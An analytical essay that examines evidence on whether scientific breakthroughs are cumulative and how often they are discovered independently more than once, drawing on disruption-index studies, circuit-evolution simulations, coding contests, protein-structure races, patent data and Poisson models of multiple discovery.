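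Alexander Krauss argues in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* (2024) that science is mainly cumulative. He examined more than 750 major discoveries, including every one that won a Nobel Prize, and found that scientists had abandoned only 1 per cent of them and had not completely abandoned any major field or any major method such as statistics or chromatography. *Science of science*, a review of research on how science works, also objects that Kuhn took his cases largely from physics up to the early twentieth century.

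Krauss's list was always likely to look cumulative, because Nobel committees try to reward results that have held up, and failed theories such as phlogiston rarely appear on lists of great discoveries. Kuhn could also accept most of what Krauss says about methods. The bigger problem for the first premise is that Krauss measured whether later scientists kept a discovery, not how far the discoverer had to go to make it. Physicists have kept general relativity for more than a century, for example, but that doesn't show it was a small step in 1915.

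Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, which the LSE announced in February 2026, is about how new methods and tools lead to breakthroughs. A new instrument can quickly make a discovery easy. Spectacle makers in the Netherlands were making telescopes by 1608, and Thomas Harriot, Johannes Fabricius, Christoph Scheiner and Galileo all saw sunspots through telescopes in 1610 and 1611.

Citations offer another measure of continuity. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) scored 25 million papers on whether later researchers who cite a paper also cite the work it was based on. If they all cite both, the paper scores −1 and counts as consolidating earlier work. If they all cite the paper alone, and nobody cites the earlier work without it, it scores 1 and counts as disruptive. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of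 DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, who used established theorems to develop a way to calculate how electrons behave in matter, scores −0.22. That paper led to a Nobel Prize, so a breakthrough does not have to overturn earlier work.

The average disruption score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about 0 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed nearly constant, while the total number of papers grew greatly. If breakthroughs came from ordinary steps at a fixed rate, their number should have grown too. This would be strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument if the index were reliable, but its reliability is doubtful. Longer reference lists alone may lower the scores, and Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, describe mixed results from attempts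 to validate the index. They plan to ask immunologists which papers were revolutionary and compare the answers with the scores.

### A lock with ten dials

A search made in steps is much shorter if the searcher can recognise each good step. Suppose a thief is trying to open a lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. If the lock gives no sign until all ten digits are right, the thief may have to try all 10,000,000,000 combinations. The thief needs at most 100 tries, ten per dial, if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit.

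Opening either lock selects one combination out of 10¹⁰, which is log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits. The clicking lock lets the thief make that selection about 3.3 bits at a time, which takes far fewer tries. A chain of mild choices can therefore amount to very strong selection, and any small harms in each step may add up the same way.

Fewer clicks mean a smaller saving. If the lock clicks only when a whole group of *k* dials is right, the thief needs at most (10/*k*) × 10*ᵏ* tries:

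| When the lock clicks | Most tries needed |
|---|---:|
| After each dial | 100 |
| After each pair of dials | 500 |
| After each group of five | 200,000 |
| Only when all ten are right | 10,000,000,000 |

Now suppose that seven dials click one by one and the last three click only when all three are set correctly. The thief needs at most 70 tries for the first seven and 1,000 for the last three, so the last three can take almost all the tries. A lock with fifty dials that each click would take at most 500 tries, half the maximum for those three. In this model, the difficulty of a discovery depends far more on the longest stretch without a signal than on the total number of steps.

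Researchers may be able to tell that a step is worth keeping before the whole discovery is complete, because an experiment works, a proof checks or somebody wants to buy a machine. Fermat's method for tangents gave the right slopes decades before anyone could justify it, so other mathematicians had good reason to build on it. Publication helps because one person can then complete a step and leave the next to someone else. But signs of progress can mislead. Ptolemaic astronomers saw one every time they corrected an error, even though their model wrongly put the Earth at the center.

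### Circuits made of circuits

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) tested stepwise search with electronic logic circuits. Their program usually began with a single part, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. At each step it picked up to twelve parts, wired them together at random, and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two 3-bit numbers. If a circuit came closer to one of these functions than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer basic parts, the program kept it and could use it as a single part in later steps.

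In 250,000 steps, Arthur and Polak's program built circuits as complicated as a 4-bit adder, which adds two four-digit binary numbers. When they cut its list of goals to functions useful for addition, it built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With a broader list, the program built a wider range of parts but took longer to reach any particular complicated circuit. Some runs with more general goals needed over 675,000 steps to build a 4-bit adder.

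They then removed the full adder from the short list of goals. A full adder adds two binary digits and a carry, as a person does for each column when adding on paper, and an engineer can link several to make a larger adder. Without that goal, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

The number of possible functions gives some idea of why. A circuit with *n* inputs and *m* outputs can have any of (2*ᵐ*) to the power 2*ⁿ* functions. For a full adder, with three inputs and two outputs, that is 4⁸, or 65,536. For a 2-bit adder it is 8¹⁶, about 281 trillion, and for an 8-bit adder the number has more than 177,000 digits. These figures overstate the difficulty, because parts wired at random are much more likely to produce some functions than others. The run without the full adder is better evidence, because Arthur and Polak changed only one goal and the search failed.

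But Arthur and Polak already knew how to build an adder when they wrote their list of intermediate goals. Researchers who want a cure or a new machine don't have a list of the right ones. The program did worse when Arthur and Polak used arbitrary functions as intermediate goals instead, and it often could not reach a final goal that was itself an arbitrary function. The method worked best where complicated things are built from simpler ones in a regular pattern.

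Sometimes the economy supplies the intermediate goals. Arthur and Polak give the example of the amplifier, which engineers built around the triode vacuum tube in 1912. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates steady waves, and these two parts led through others to radio broadcasting. Telephone companies needed amplifiers for long-distance calls, so engineers had a reason to build them whether or not they foresaw broadcasting.

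### Recombination and the adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. Arthur and Polak prefer "adjacent probable", which is closer to what "reachable" means here. A program that combines at most twelve parts at a time could produce a huge number of circuits at its next step, but it has a reasonable chance of finding only some of them. Each useful new part changes which circuits those are. After the program found a circuit for OR, for example, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs.

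New parts also create more useless combinations. Ten parts make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. If the number of useful pairs doesn't grow as quickly, a random pair becomes less likely to be useful as knowledge accumulates. Even when the prerequisites for a discovery exist, a researcher needs some reason to combine those particular ones, which a framework or a commercial need can provide.

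If researchers with similar knowledge have similar next steps open to them, it should be possible to predict where duplicate discoveries will occur. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, say this is now possible. They cite recent work in which researchers use a field's publications to map how close its ideas are to one another, then predict which papers will appear as near-simultaneous twins. This supports the view that researchers in a field have similar next steps within reach, although these papers may well be easier discoveries than most.

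Recombination can also produce things that gradual improvement would not. Arthur, in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, points out that the jet engine did not come from accumulating small changes to the piston engine. But engineers already knew its main parts. They used turbines in power stations and compressors to force air into piston engines. The jet engine was therefore a smaller step from all the machines engineers knew how to make, taken together, than from the piston engine alone.

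### Tweaks and leaps

Arthur and Polak's program wired parts together blindly, which people rarely do. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied programmers instead. The software company MathWorks ran 19 week-long contests between 1998 and 2012, with an average of 120 participants each. Nobody could compute a perfect answer to the problems in the time available, so entries could always be improved. For most of each contest, everyone could see every entry's code and score, and copy any of the code.

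Miu and colleagues measured how much code each entry in a series of coding contests shared with the current leader. They called small changes to the leader's code tweaks and very different solutions leaps. Of the 47,967 entries, only about 6 per cent took the lead, and fewer than 4 per cent consisted mostly of new lines. On average, the best solution in a contest was 40 times better than the first.

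Among entries that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to 1. Among all entries the ratio was only 2 or 3 to 1, so a tweak was roughly five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But successful leaps gained much more. On a scale that makes the contests comparable, they improved the score by an average of 0.0033, compared with 0.0003 for successful tweaks. Sixteen average tweaks would therefore add 0.0048 for every 0.0033 added by a leap, so leaps supplied about two-fifths of the improvement, although they were only one in seventeen of the new leaders. This estimate is rough because the gains varied enormously.

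Successful leaps also built on earlier work, drawing directly on about three recent entries on average, compared with two for successful tweaks. Miu and colleagues think that leaps often put old code to a new use. In a follow-up, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), they found that progress came mainly from people who switched between copying and innovating, rather than from those who nearly always did one or the other.

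The contests therefore only partly support the stepwise account, even though their conditions were unusually favorable to progress by small steps. Participants got an exact score for every attempt and could copy the best solution immediately, while a biologist may wait years for a result that turns out to be ambiguous. If leaps were that important in the contests, they are probably at least as important in most research.

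### When the next step looks worse

The contests also had a weakness familiar to scientists. Participants converged on the leading entry's approach, and the variety of code fell as the week went on. They were likely to neglect an idea that did not take the lead immediately, even if a few days' work might have made it the best. Miu and colleagues suggest that people may stick with an approach largely because so much effort has already gone into it.

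Biologists call this kind of obstacle a fitness valley. A population can reach a higher peak only by first becoming less fit, and a process that keeps only improvements will never do that. The Copernican system was in such a valley for more than sixty years. A valley is harder to cross than a series of steps that show no progress until the last one, because the right move at first makes results worse, which discourages people from making it. Valleys may explain some of the very long delays between an invention's prerequisites and the invention itself.

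A step that makes things worse at first can still lead to something better. Arthur and Polak compare their results with a 2003 experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues, in which small self-copying programs evolved complex abilities only when simpler ones earned a reward. Some of the mutations that led to a complex ability made a program worse when they first appeared, but the programs carrying them survived long enough for another mutation to make up for the damage.

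People can pursue a design that is worse at first if a theory lets them calculate that it will eventually be better. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930, when it would have been a poor replacement for the propeller. Jets are inefficient at the speeds aircraft then flew, and no available metal could stand the heat for long. The British Air Ministry turned him down, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee. But he had worked out that a jet would outperform propellers at high speed and altitude, and private investors eventually paid for an engine, which he ran in 1937. In Germany Hans von Ohain, apparently working independently, persuaded the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel to back a similar idea, and a Heinkel jet flew in August 1939. Both men needed backers who would pay for an engine that was, for the time being, worse than those already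 on sale.

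## How often discoveries are made more than once

The jet engine would be one more entry on a long list of "multiples", discoveries made independently more than once. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 in 1922, and Merton later worked from 264. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton collected 1,434, which took a decade of searching by hand, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). These lists don't show what share of discoveries are multiples, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once in the same way. Simonton's cases run from 1350 to 1990. If historians would recognise 3,000 discoveries of similar importance from that period, nearly half were multiples, but if they would recognise 100,000, the share is under 1.5 per cent.

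The economist Matt Clancy makes the same complaint about lists in *How common is independent discovery?* and collects the attempts to measure how often it happens. The results differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Scoops

Scientists are scooped when someone else independently reaches the same result and publishes it first. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. In *Competition in Science* (1974) he reported that more than 60 per cent had been scooped at least once, and that about a third worried about being scooped on their current work. Clancy gives the share ever scooped as 63 per cent and adds that 1.2 per cent had already been scooped on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being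 scooped over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent.

That looks low beside the 63 per cent. At 2.5 per cent per project, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63 per cent chance of being scooped at least once. With 20 projects, the chance per project would have to be about 5 per cent. Perhaps the respondents used a looser standard when recalling their careers. The 1.2 per cent also leaves out anyone who lost a race and dropped the project, since it was no longer current.

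Structural biology has much better records. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape, and biologists usually work out the shape by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them. Journals require them to deposit the result in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps it private until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure before either version is released, neither can have copied it from the archive.

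Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive's dates to find such races. They counted two proteins as the same if their amino-acid sequences were at least 50 per cent similar. Between 1999 and 2017 they found 1,611 races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 per cent. In one race, teams in California and the Netherlands deposited nearly identical structures a week apart in 2013. The Dutch team had collected its data seven months earlier, but the Californians published first.

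A project had a 2.9 per cent chance of being scooped. Clancy describes this figure as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer, which is a different quantity. The archive holds about 30,000 groups of similar proteins, so 1,611 races would mean that roughly one group in twenty had a race.

Even this leaves out teams that were scooped earlier in their work. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Among the cases with usable dates, they found 1,778 such teams, compared with 979 scooped after depositing, so counting both would nearly triple the number of scoops. Not all of these teams made the discovery independently, because they could use the winner's structure to finish their own, but they had chosen the same problem and were well into it. Teams that gave up without depositing anything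 do not appear in the data.

The archive is the best evidence available on the rate of multiples, but it covers an unusual kind of research. A structural biologist knows the question before starting, it has one right answer, and 91 per cent of structures come from the same technique. These conditions make duplicates more likely and easier to spot. A count of protein structures can show how often two teams answer a known question at the same time, but not how often two people think of the same new question.

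### Words, citations and patents

In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) collected 6,456 papers by people interested in evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They searched the papers from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms new to the collection. Clancy reports that 3,488 of the new terms appeared again in at least one later year, and that 197 of these, or 5.6 per cent, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers may share an author, so Clancy guesses that the share introduced independently is nearer 2 or 3 per cent.

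Painter and colleagues concentrated on five terms that appeared in every later year: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. They traced these to 22 papers and found 19 independent introductions, meaning that the papers shared no authors and did not cite each other. But they counted the arrival of a term in their collection as the innovation, even though biologists elsewhere were already using all five. Of the five papers that introduced "triglyceride" in 2009, one is about the lungs of rats and another about diet in Samoa, so the shared term does not show that they made the same discovery. The 5.6 per cent is therefore weak evidence about multiples, even after Clancy's correction.

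The management researcher Michaël Bikard used citations to look for simultaneous discoveries, because when two teams deserve credit for one finding, later authors tend to cite both papers inside the same brackets. In PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, he found 10,927 pairs that researchers often cite this way. These pairs include at most 21,854 papers, or 0.07 per cent of the database. The two papers in a pair usually have similar wording and close dates, and journals often printed them back to back.

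The count of 21,854 papers is a minimum, because Bikard's method requires both papers to have at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both to be available in full. Hill and Stein point out that it also misses cases where one team got nearly all the credit or the other gave up. The rate of multiple discovery is below 3 per cent only if more than about one PubMed paper in 40 could have qualified, and Clancy does not know how many could. Clancy argues that one in 100 would be enough to put the rate well below 3 per cent, but one in 100 is 293,000 papers, which makes the rate 7.5 per cent.

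Both the lowest and the highest estimates of how often discoveries are made more than once come from patents. Clancy counts 1,329 decisions in US patent interferences from 1998 to 2014, which is 0.02 per cent of the about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period. That figure leaves out rivals who backed off before an interference began.

Examiners also reject applications because an existing patent covers the idea. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, examiners cited about 14 per cent to reject applications that other people filed over the following decade. Many of those applicants narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. Clancy estimates that at most 8 per cent of the patents stopped a later application altogether, which is 400 times the interference rate.

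Some of the blocked applicants must have read the earlier patent and tried to get a variation past the examiner, but others did not know about it. Around 2000 the patent office began to publish most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent, and the number of new applications that clashed with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. That fall is fairly good evidence of independent reinvention, because earlier publication would not have reduced the clashes if everyone had been copying. But both figures leave out inventors who search the records, find their idea there and never apply.

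### How long an abandoned idea would wait

The argument about reachability depends less on whether two people made a discovery in the same year than on how long everyone else would have taken if the first had given up. Clancy estimates this roughly from the rate of scoops. If someone drops an idea, and each later year there is a chance *p* that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰.

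| Yearly chance that someone else publishes | Chance it is still unpublished after 20 years | Years until publication is as likely as not |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

If Clancy's range of 2 to 3 per cent for the average idea is the chance each year that someone else publishes it, an abandoned idea would more likely than not still be unpublished two decades later. If the range instead covers a two-year project, the chance that the idea is still unpublished rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. On these figures, for most research no one else is close to publishing the same result, which is evidence against the view that the next step in science is always open to many people.

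However, the most reliable figure behind that range, Hill and Stein's 2.9 per cent, covers only the months between a team's deposit and the release of its structure. If those months average four, the yearly chance is about 8.5 per cent, and only about 17 per cent of abandoned structures would still be unsolved after 20 years. That 17 per cent is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the number of rivals stays constant for 20 years, when it is likely to be highest just after a protein becomes solvable. Still, the pessimistic result depends heavily on treating a few months' risk as a year's.

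Clancy names two other weaknesses. The chance may change over time, since new knowledge can make a missed idea easier to find, or a field can lose interest in it. Ideas also differ in how many people are looking for them. If one idea in ten has a 20 per cent chance each year and the other nine each have a 0.6 per cent chance, the average is still about 2.5 per cent. But after 20 years, someone would have published 99 per cent of the popular ideas and only 11 per cent of the rest.

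### Important problems draw more rivals

Most papers have no rival team that would have made the same discovery, but breakthroughs still could, because there is good evidence that important problems attract more competition. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only facts available before the work started, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months faster, and did the work less well. In a survey experiment covering several other sciences, researchers likewise expected more competition for projects described as more promising.

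Other evidence also suggests that important work is more likely to be duplicated. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have been scooped, and Clancy notes that this holds after accounting for how much they publish. Patents that are valuable by various measures are also more likely to block later applications. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein put the chance of a scoop at 8.1 per cent for a sample of high-profile projects, against 2.9 per cent overall. They chose the sample to match a very promising project that they asked structural biologists about. The biologists guessed a 27 per cent chance of a scoop, although some may have been thinking of rivals whose work overlapped in ways the archive does not record.

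Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific knowledge is robust but the branches and twigs are not. His calculation assumes that an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being published each year, which leaves only 12 per cent unpublished after 20 years. If important ideas are only 60 per cent more likely than average to have a rival, their yearly chance is between 3.2 and 4.8 per cent, and between 37 and 52 per cent would still be unpublished after 20 years. The 8.1 per cent for high-profile structures supports Clancy better, especially since it too covers only a few months.

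Researchers also compete to make a discovery only if they can tell beforehand that it will matter. Clancy thinks the discoveries that could most easily have been missed are those whose importance nobody foresaw, because few people were looking and the next person to look might not have come along for a long time. Mendel's experiments with peas were probably an example.

A problem can also be hard even when many teams are competing to solve it. The busiest group of proteins in the archive received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. With that many teams at work, it can be very likely that someone will make a discovery, even if each team is unlikely to make it.

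### Are breakthroughs usually multiples?

Li and colleagues tried to answer this directly with the disruption index, the citation score that Park and colleagues used to compare papers over time. For a given paper, let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The score is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

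A paper with *a* = 80, *b* = 20 and *c* = 100 scores 60/200, or 0.3.

Li and colleagues interpret the score as a contest between a paper and its most-cited reference. That reference typically has about 40 per cent of all citations to the paper's references, so *c* is roughly two and a half times the reference's citation count. If the paper and this reference have equally many citations, the paper can score at most about 1/3.5, or 0.29. To score higher, the paper has to overtake the reference in citations, which Li and colleagues call displacement. When several papers displace the same reference, Li and colleagues treat those papers as independent versions of one discovery.

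Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and scored above 0.2, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference. Most groups were small and a few were very large. Merton's and Simonton's lists and the protein races have a similar distribution, which does not fit the probability model usually applied to multiples. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs "emerge in multiples rather than as singular events".

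A long tail of group sizes doesn't show how common multiples are, since it could appear even if nine breakthroughs in ten were singletons. Li and colleagues count 624 multiples in their citation database, and those groups would have to average about ten papers each to contain even half of the 12,564 papers. The tail may exist because a few papers get far more citations than the rest. Those papers are more often someone's most-cited reference, and that alone would produce some very large groups.

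The method also assumes that papers which displace the same reference report the same discovery. This is sometimes true, as when Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 built on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and independently proved that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in formal logic. Li and colleagues' other main example is less convincing. They say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix in 1953 independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, replacing an incorrect three-stranded model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's unpublished measurements to build their model, so the two papers were not independent. Franklin and Gosling's paper also lacks the pairing of bases, which suggested how DNA copies itself.

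Several papers on Li and colleagues' own lists of breakthroughs show how loosely a discovery can be connected to its paper's most-cited reference. Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper founded the modern study of chaos, but its most-cited reference is a 1916 study of convection in a layer of fluid. Another paper that displaced that study would probably be about convection. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced the first planet found around a star like the Sun. Their most-cited reference is a survey of double stars, so by this method an astronomer who published a much better survey of double stars might also count as having found the planet.

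Li and colleagues support their reading with subject labels. Of the most disruptive 2 per cent of papers, 62 per cent share a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5 per cent for papers labelled at random. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, and scientists mostly cite work in their own field. A better comparison would be with ordinary papers, which presumably also share a field with their most-cited reference most of the time.

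Timing is also a problem. According to *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), which uses the same index, some displacements take months and others take decades. If two papers displace the same reference 30 years apart, the later authors have very likely read the earlier paper. The scores are also unstable. Turing's paper scores 0.71 in *Innovation by Displacement* but only 0.22 in Li and colleagues' list, just above the threshold of 0.2. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, scores 0.03 on the same list, so the test would exclude it.

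### One citation between co-discoverers

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a more serious fault in the index, which can give some of its lowest scores to real multiples. In 1964 Peter Higgs published an explanation of how particles get their mass, and François Englert and Robert Brout published theirs at about the same time. Because Higgs cited Englert and Brout, the formula counted later papers that cited both in *b* instead of *a*, as if they relied on Higgs's sources as well as on Higgs. Higgs's paper scores −0.27, in the bottom 0.1 per cent of all papers, but without that one citation it would score 0.28, near the top.

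The same thing happened with the J/ψ particle, which teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced on the same day in November 1974. Each team cited the other, and both papers have negative scores. A test that keeps only papers scoring above 0.2 would exclude both, along with Higgs's paper and Englert and Brout's, which scores 0.15. Li and colleagues' filter therefore removes some of the best-documented multiples in physics, and their grouping includes papers that have little in common.

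Kim and colleagues propose a measure that depends less on single citations. They trained a program on long chains of citations, much as language researchers train programs on sentences, to assign each paper two positions in an abstract space. One position lies near the work the paper drew on and the other near the work that later drew on it. The further apart they are, the more the paper changed what came afterwards. Across 23.7 million papers, this distance helped identify Nobel Prize-winning papers even after accounting for citation counts, while the disruption index did not. The ten prize-winning and other landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most all shared a discovery with another paper, though in some cases the same authors wrote both.

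The second position can also help find multiples, because two papers that report the same discovery should lead to the same later work. Among about 330,000 physics papers, Kim and colleagues found 18,417 pairs from the same year whose later influence was most alike. These pairs are only candidates, because every paper has a closest match, whether or not the two report the same discovery. The researchers checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations, excluding review articles. In 34 cases, the authors acknowledged that a separate team had the same result. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers, and the remaining 16 were not simultaneous discoveries.

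For an automatic search, 34 out of 80 is a good result, and the search found recent multiples that are on none of the old lists. But this fraction can't be used as the share of breakthroughs that are multiples, because all 80 papers came from pairs picked for their similarity. Estimating that share would require checking every physics paper with more than 300 citations for a second discoverer, including papers that closely resemble no other.

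## What the counts say about how likely a discovery was

Researchers can also estimate that share without a list of singletons. If many people are trying to make discoveries and each is unlikely to succeed, the numbers of discoveries with two, three and four discoverers should follow a known pattern. Researchers can work backwards from those numbers to estimate how many discoveries had one discoverer and how many had none. The same calculation gives a rough chance that any one researcher would have made a particular discovery.

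### Apples picked blindfold

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree. If there are 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people each grab one at random, some apples will have several hands on them and others none. Each person has a 0.999 chance of missing a particular apple, so the chance that all 1,000 people miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.368, and about 368 apples stay untouched.

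Now suppose that *N* researchers could make a discovery, and that each has a chance *p* of making it, whatever the others do. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *k* of them succeed:

P(*k*) = [*N*! / (*k*!(*N* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Here *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1, and the part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose which *k* researchers succeed. When *N* is large and *p* is small, the answer depends almost entirely on their product, *m* = *Np*, which is the average number of discoverers per discovery. The formula then simplifies to the Poisson distribution:

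P(*k*) = *e*⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

where *e* is about 2.718. On Price's tree *m* is 1, so about 368 apples have no hands on them, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 15 have four. In all, 264 apples have more than one.

Merton's list of multiples also has 264 entries, but the totals match only because the model used 1,000 apples and 1,000 people. With 2,000 of each, it would have given 528. The model can therefore be tested only on the proportions of doubles, triples and so on.

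### An estimate from Merton's list

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, counted 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five and 11 had six or more.

Dividing the Poisson formula for three discoverers by the formula for two leaves *m*/3. Setting this equal to 51/179 gives an *m* of about 0.85. With that average, 43 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 36 per cent have one, and 21 per cent have two or more.

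If 1,000 researchers were in a position to make each discovery, *p* is 0.85/1,000, or about 1 in 1,200. That is roughly 10 bits of selection, counting each researcher as one draw. But the 1,000 is a guess, and it can't be estimated from the list, which determines only the product *Np*. With 100 researchers the selection is about 7 bits, and with 100,000 it is about 17.

Funding agencies wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication", and in 1963 Merton warned that if they paid only one or two teams to work on a problem, a discovery that had looked inevitable might not happen. He did not know how many scientists it would take to make a solution likely, but the number can be estimated from the Poisson model. The chance that everybody fails is *e*⁻ᵐ, which is 43 per cent with 1,000 researchers and 18 per cent with 2,000. Getting it down to 5 per cent takes about 3,500.

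The estimate looks too high, though, because it makes more than a third of all successful discoveries multiples (21 out of 57). In the protein archive that Hill and Stein studied, only about one in twenty groups of similar proteins had a race. Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of the psychologist's papers, lists a 1975 study of 12,761 major contributions to Western science and technology up to 1900, and a 1979 study of 579 multiples. Even if all 579 were among the 12,761, they would make up less than 5 per cent. This is a loose comparison, since the samples served different purposes and nobody has searched the larger one for second discoverers. But raising the share from 5 per cent to 37 would take a great many overlooked multiples.

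### The long tail

Under the model, quadruplets divided by triplets should also equal *m*/4, and quintuplets divided by quadruplets should equal *m*/5. If one Poisson curve described all the discoveries, every ratio would give about the same *m*. Instead, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets gives about 1.3, and the ratio of quintuplets to quadruplets gives about 1.8.

There are only six quintuplets, so some of that rise could be luck. The 11 discoveries with six or more discoverers are much harder to explain by luck, because a curve with a mean of 0.85 predicts only 0.3 such discoveries.

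The natural explanation is that discoveries differ in difficulty and in how many people are looking for them. Most doublets come from the large number of discoveries with a low mean. Discoveries with five or six claimants are mostly ones that were easy, popular or both, so the later ratios reflect a higher mean. It takes very little variety to improve the fit. Suppose that 19 discoveries in 20 have a mean of 0.6 and the twentieth has a mean of 2.5:

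| Discoverers | Merton's list | Price's apples (mean 1) | One mean of 0.85 | Means of 0.6 and 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 51 | 49 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 |

The last two columns are scaled to give 179 doublets. The mixture still predicts too few very large multiples. Li and colleagues found the same kind of long tail in Simonton's collection and the protein data.

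In the mixture, everyone misses 53 per cent of the possible discoveries, compared with 43 per cent before, but the data give little support even to that figure. Adding 10,000 much harder discoveries, each with a mean of 0.01, to the roughly 1,700 in the mixture would raise the share that everyone misses to 92 per cent. But it would add only about 100 singletons and, on average, half a doublet, so nobody would notice the change in a list of multiples. Such a list gives good evidence about discoveries that several people were likely to make and almost none about the rest.

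### Simonton's argument from chance

Simonton argued in 1978 that multiples do not prove discoveries inevitable, because many attempts that each have a small chance of success would also produce them. He found that Price's Poisson model accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's counts and those of Ogburn and Thomas.

If discoveries were inevitable in the apple-picking model, the mean number of times each one is made would have to be high. With a mean of 5, fewer than 1 per cent would never be made, but quadruplets would be twice as common as doublets. On Merton's list, doublets are ten times as common as quadruplets. Simonton concluded that discoveries are so improbable that a large proportion are never made, and that the course of science and technology is therefore largely indeterminate. He gave luck so much weight that he thought the great-genius theory did no better than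 the inevitability theory.

In 1979 he tested the three explanations (the state of knowledge at the time, genius and chance) against his data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance fit the data best, followed by the state of knowledge. He combined the three in one probabilistic account that kept some of the main features of each.

Simonton is right that multiples don't prove inevitability, but the close fit to the Poisson curve is less impressive than it sounds. Price's apple model accounts for 99 per cent of the variation across the five rows of Merton's counts, even though it predicts fewer than one discovery in the last row, where Merton had 11. Doublets are so much more common than larger multiples that almost any curve that falls at about the right speed will fit well by this measure.

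A Poisson pattern also does not show that prerequisites are unimportant. The model takes *m* as given, and *m* depends in large part on prerequisites. Earlier work could bring a discovery within reach without making it certain to happen soon, and chance could still decide who makes it and in which year.

### When news stops the search

Price's model assumes that the pickers all reach up at once, without knowing what the others are doing. But scientists usually stop looking for a discovery once they hear that someone has made it. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a model that allows for this, the negative contagious Poisson, in which one success lowers the chance of another. They argued that it fits the historical counts better than Price's model, and that communication between scientists explains why large multiples are rare.

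Simonton replied in 1986 that the contagion was too small to matter. In an ordinary Poisson distribution, the variance (a measure of how widely the counts are spread) equals the mean. Negative contagion makes it smaller than the mean, and positive contagion makes it larger. In all three collections (his own, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's), he found the two nearly equal, with a slight excess of variance. If anything, one discovery seemed to make another more likely. He added that both models imply that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made (he calls these "nulltons").

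The reply answers Brannigan and Wanner's formula well, but it is weaker against their idea. News of a discovery reduces the spread in the counts, while differences in difficulty and popularity increase it. Both effects are well documented, and they could nearly cancel out even if both are large.

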